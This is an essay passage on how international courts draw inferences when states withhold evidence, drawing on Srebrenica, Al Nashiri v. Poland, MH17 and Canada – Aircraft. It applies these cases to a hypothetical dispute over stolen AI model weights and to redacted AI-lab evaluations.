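### Serbia's defence council records

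The Supreme Defence Council was one of Yugoslavia's top decision-making bodies during the Bosnian war. Belgrade gave records of the council's meetings to the UN tribunal trying Slobodan Milošević, on condition that some passages stayed secret. Prosecutors used the records extensively, according to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007).

In the Srebrenica case, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), Bosnia had only an edited version of documents that Serbia held. It asked the International Court of Justice to make Serbia produce the full text, and Serbia pleaded military secrecy and national security. The Court declined Bosnia's request because Bosnia already had a great deal of other evidence, especially from the public records of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that the judges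 could draw their own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not say that they had drawn any.

The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the records could reasonably be expected to shed light on the central questions in the case, including whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. He believed the Court should have asked for them and, if Serbia refused, shifted the burden of proof or at least allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inferences, as it had allowed Britain to do in 1949.

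I find this criticism persuasive. Bosnia had as little access to the evidence as Britain did, and the judges even knew which documents were incomplete.

Nobody can be sure that the full records would have changed the result. Pescanik, a Serbian website, points out that the tribunal's judges had those records when they ruled in June 2004 that they "could be satisfied" that Milošević had joined a plan to destroy part of the Bosnian Muslims as a group. But the judges were deciding only whether the prosecution's case was strong enough to continue, and Milošević died before a verdict. An article listed on Balkan Witness, a site that collects articles about the wars, argues that documents later published in Montenegro hint that the ICJ was wrong.

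Such documents may appear too late to use. The ICJ can revise a judgment if a decisive new fact emerges, but only within ten years. Bosnia's former representative requested a revision in February 2017, days before the deadline. The Court did not consider the request because Bosnia's authorities had not decided to make it.

Even without the missing passages, the Court found that Belgrade must have been aware of a serious risk at Srebrenica. Those passages mattered more to the allegations that Serbia had directed the killers or knowingly helped them. In a model-weights case, missing files would likewise matter most to a claim that officials knew about a particular weakness.

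### A secret prison in Poland

Seven years later, the European Court of Human Rights dealt differently with a government that withheld its files. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the United States suspects of involvement in the 2000 bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, complained that the CIA had held and tortured him at a Polish intelligence base.

He could not give the judges his own account. The CIA had moved him blindfolded between places he could not identify, and the United States treated his memories of captivity as classified. No Polish record named him, and the judges accepted that they had no direct evidence he had ever been in Poland.

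They worked out where he had been by comparing dates from several sources, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014) sets out in detail:

| Evidence | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified American documents | The CIA interrogated al-Nashiri at one secret site until December 4, 2002, then moved him and Abu Zubaydah, another prisoner, to a second site | Which country the second site was in |
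| Flight data | A plane that the CIA used for prisoners left Bangkok on December 4 and landed the next day at Szymany, near the Polish base | Whether al-Nashiri was on board |
| Polish Border Guard records | The plane arrived with eight passengers and left 47 minutes later with none | Whether it had carried prisoners, whom nobody listed as passengers |
| European parliamentary inquiries | Airport staff and officials described unusual landings | Who many of the sources were |
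| Expert witnesses | The transfer of the two prisoners was the only explanation they could find for the flight | How reliable their confidential sources were |

The CIA's public documents did not name Poland, and the flight data did not name al-Nashiri, but the dates in the two sources matched too closely for coincidence. The CIA's inspector general also recorded that a site closed on September 22, 2003, the day of the last CIA landing at Szymany, in Poland.

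### How the judges inferred that Poland knew

Al-Nashiri could have been in Poland without the government knowing why the Americans had come. To decide what Poland knew, the judges looked at what its officials had done:

- Before each landing, the Border Guard's headquarters or a military intelligence official telephoned the airport about an "American aircraft".
- Airport staff had to stay in the terminal while soldiers and border guards secured the grounds.
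- The planes stopped at the far end of the runway, out of sight of the control tower. Vans with tinted windows and the intelligence base's registration plates drove up to them.
- Somebody paid the landing fees in cash the next day, at several times the normal rate.
- Polish air traffic controllers guided planes to Szymany without valid flight plans. In June 2003, for instance, the plan for one flight gave its destination as Warsaw.

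The judges found it "inconceivable" that the CIA had used the airport and the base without some earlier arrangement, so they didn't need to decide whether the two governments had made a formal agreement. One witness, the Polish senator Józef Pinior, said an informant had told him about a draft that included instructions for what to do if a prisoner died.

The judges concluded that Poland knew "the nature and purposes of the CIA activities", according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. This finding of actual knowledge covered only the secret detention. The experts had testified that Polish officials were not in the interrogation rooms. On the torture, the judges held that Poland *ought* to have known it was exposing prisoners to a serious risk, partly because newspapers and human rights groups had already reported how the United States treated such people.

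A claimant in a model-weights case could combine the two kinds of knowledge in the same way. It might prove that the regulator actually knew about a developer's weak security, and argue that the government should have known from published tests how much harm a stolen model could do.

The judges also counted Poland's behaviour towards the later inquiries as evidence of its knowledge. Over eighteen months, Poland gave the Council of Europe's investigator, Dick Marty, none of its own records of CIA flights. This seems to me weaker evidence than the landings. A different government had taken office by then, and it may have wanted to protect the country's reputation or its alliance with the United States, whatever its predecessors had known.

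The inference turned out to be right. In December 2014, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, Poland's president when the site operated, acknowledged that he had let the CIA use it but denied knowing about the torture.

### What Poland's refusal added

States that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights must give the court "all necessary facilities" to examine a case. The judges repeatedly asked Poland for documents from its criminal investigation into the prison. Poland replied that the investigation was secret and that the court's rules did not protect classified papers well enough. It never argued that disclosure would endanger national security.

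The judges had promised to keep the material confidential, and they held a closed hearing. Poland brought an extract from the file to that hearing but wanted the judges and the applicants' Polish lawyers to read it on the spot and give it back. When the judges asked for an edited copy within two weeks, Poland refused.

In a case against Poland, the European Court of Human Rights held that a government needs "reasonable and solid grounds" for secrecy. If it has them, the judges may ask it to remove sensitive passages or supply a summary. A government cannot justify withholding a document by citing its own secrecy laws or blaming another part of the state. Poland had failed to meet its duty, so the judges were entitled to draw inferences from its conduct.

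The judges did not treat Poland's refusal as proof of everything al-Nashiri alleged. Under the court's rules, an applicant must first make a *prima facie* case, meaning one with enough evidence to succeed if nobody answers it. The judges spent many pages on the flights, the documents and the witnesses, though Poland had made their task easier by not contesting the facts. Adam Bodnar of Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights said they had "accepted all the arguments presented by the applicants" because the government had not fully informed them, which makes the decision sound too automatic.

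### How far the Polish case resembles a theft of weights

*Al Nashiri* is the closest modern parallel for a claimant trying to prove from outside that a government knew about something hidden on its territory. The judges used records from several countries and asked whether an innocent explanation could account for all of them. They did this without seeing the respondent's secret files, and they did not need a confession.

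But the CIA needed Polish officials to clear the runway, guide the planes and provide the base, so the officials' own actions showed that they knew something. A developer can have bad security without any official being involved. The landings also left records with the airport and Europe's air traffic authorities, whereas most traces of a weak password are inside the company.

The parallel is closer if the government takes part in the developer's security. For example, an intelligence agency might vet the company's staff, or a ministry might supply guards for its data centre. Contracts, visitor logs and payments could then show that officials regularly dealt with the place where the weights were kept. The claimant would still have to prove that those officials had learned of the weakness, because they could know about a server without knowing whether it was secure, whereas anyone who knows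 about a prison knows that it holds prisoners.

The European Court of Human Rights also had stronger rules to rely on than the ICJ does. Poland had accepted a treaty duty to provide evidence, whereas Article 49 only lets the ICJ ask for it. The European court also sometimes expects a government to explain what happened to people in its custody, because only the government can know. The ICJ has no similar rule for what happens on companies' computers.

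### When the respondent stops taking part

Russia stopped taking part in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* after the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights continued without it, because Russia remained answerable for acts before September 16 of that year. Under the court's rules, judges may draw inferences when a party fails to participate effectively, but the other side does not win automatically.

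In July 2025, the judges found that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate. They still had to establish what had happened in eastern Ukraine and elsewhere from reports by international organisations, witness statements and other evidence. For flight MH17, they did not need to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for both.

A respondent's absence would cause more trouble in a model-weights case than in the MH17 case. Investigators could study MH17's wreckage and the videos of the launcher without Russia's help. Comparing a leaked model directly with the original requires the original weights, which would be on a computer in the respondent state. The court could hold the state's silence against it, but could not make that comparison without the weights.

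### Business secrets in Canada – Aircraft

Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization in the 1990s that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of how a state agency had financed one airline's purchase. Canada refused because the details were commercially sensitive. The panel had adopted special procedures to protect business secrets, but Canada did not think they were good enough.

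In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), a WTO panel decided that Brazil had not produced enough evidence to justify an inference against Canada. Brazil appealed, and the Appellate Body held that Canada had been obliged to answer the panel's request for information and that panels may draw an inference when a government withholds information. It stressed that such an inference is a conclusion panels can reasonably draw from all the facts, including the refusal, and not a punishment.

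The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it would not overrule the panel's judgment. Canada therefore won on that point, even though it had breached its duty by withholding the information.

The ruling helps a claimant in one respect, because the Appellate Body held that a panel may ask for information before the complaining state has made a prima facie case. If the ICJ took the same approach, the claimant could request an inspection report early and would need the stronger evidence only later, when asking the judges to draw an inference against the respondent from its refusal.

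### What Anthropic withheld

AI developers have business secrets, and even a developer that cooperates with outsiders may withhold most of the best evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not the security of its model weights. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it publish its main conclusions, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

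Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. There is no reason to assume the redacted material was damning. METR had seen it and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR was also free to publish criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

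How much a company redacts also depends on the subject. An earlier METR study of whether AI agents could escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no important redactions beyond those it described, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report on research acceleration, and the company refused on December 4, 2026. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair wrote back the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

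His second request makes a refusal harder to justify, because a company worried about competitors seeing a document has less reason to withhold it from readers who promise not to publish it. A court could use the same approach. It could also borrow from METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which let METR disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A respondent state that won't produce its files could at least give the judges a similar table.

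But a company's refusal is not a refusal by its home state. If the developer won't release an audit that the government has never seen, the missing audit is not evidence of what officials knew.

### National security as a reason for silence

A respondent could also say that its files are secret for reasons of national security, and this may well be true. An inspection report could reveal vulnerabilities in a developer's network to another thief, although this argument is weaker once the developer has fixed them.

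Governments often keep quiet even when they have little to hide. In January 2026, a British minister was asked which companies' models the UK AI Security Institute had tested before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It would be unreasonable to infer from this reply that the tests had gone badly.

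In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the American government block testimony by two former CIA contractors about a CIA prison in Poland, though the European Court of Human Rights had publicly described the prison eight years earlier. The government argued that official confirmation would damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. A state that refuses on this ground is protecting its relations with those services, even though the information is hardly secret.

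A claimant should ask for documents that it knows exist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. In a case against the United States, the ICJ could ask for that framework by name. The United States could much more easily refuse a request for "all files about weaknesses at AI companies".

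### When a court should hold a refusal against the respondent

In a 2006 article, the lawyer Jeremy Sharpe set out conditions for adverse inferences in international arbitration. With the safeguards for secrets from *Al Nashiri* added, a court could reasonably draw one in a model-weights case if:

- the claimant has produced the evidence it can get, and this already points towards the disputed fact;
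- the respondent has the document or can obtain it;
- the court has asked for it and made clear that a refusal may count against the respondent;
- the court has offered a safe way to produce it, such as redaction or review by an independent expert;
- the respondent has given no convincing reason for refusing;
- the inference fits what such a document would normally contain.

The claimant's own secrecy could be a problem. If the claimant refuses to produce a recording of the respondent's officials, the judges may have little sympathy for its complaint about a missing inspection report.

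A hypothetical example shows why the offer of protection matters. Suppose governments refuse to produce 80 per cent of damaging reports. Without safeguards, they also refuse to produce 60 per cent of harmless ones, out of habit or caution. With good safeguards, they refuse only 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

| How likely the judges thought it was that the report was damaging | After a refusal without safeguards | After a refusal despite good safeguards |
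|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% |
| 50% | 57% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% |

A state's refusal to produce its files hardly changes the strength of the case against it unless safeguards are in place. With safeguards, the refusal can make a fairly strong case very strong, but a claimant that starts with almost no evidence is still more likely to be wrong than right.

The judges should also infer only what the missing document could have shown. If the regulator will not produce its report on contractors' access to a developer's servers, the judges might conclude that the report described a serious weakness, but they could not conclude that thieves used it or that the weights on the attackers' server came from that developer.

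Requiring the claimant to make an initial case also protects respondents from abuse. Otherwise a government could invent a leak at a developer in a rival state and demand the developer's security files in court. The respondent would have to either show a hostile state how the weights are protected or lose the case because it refused.
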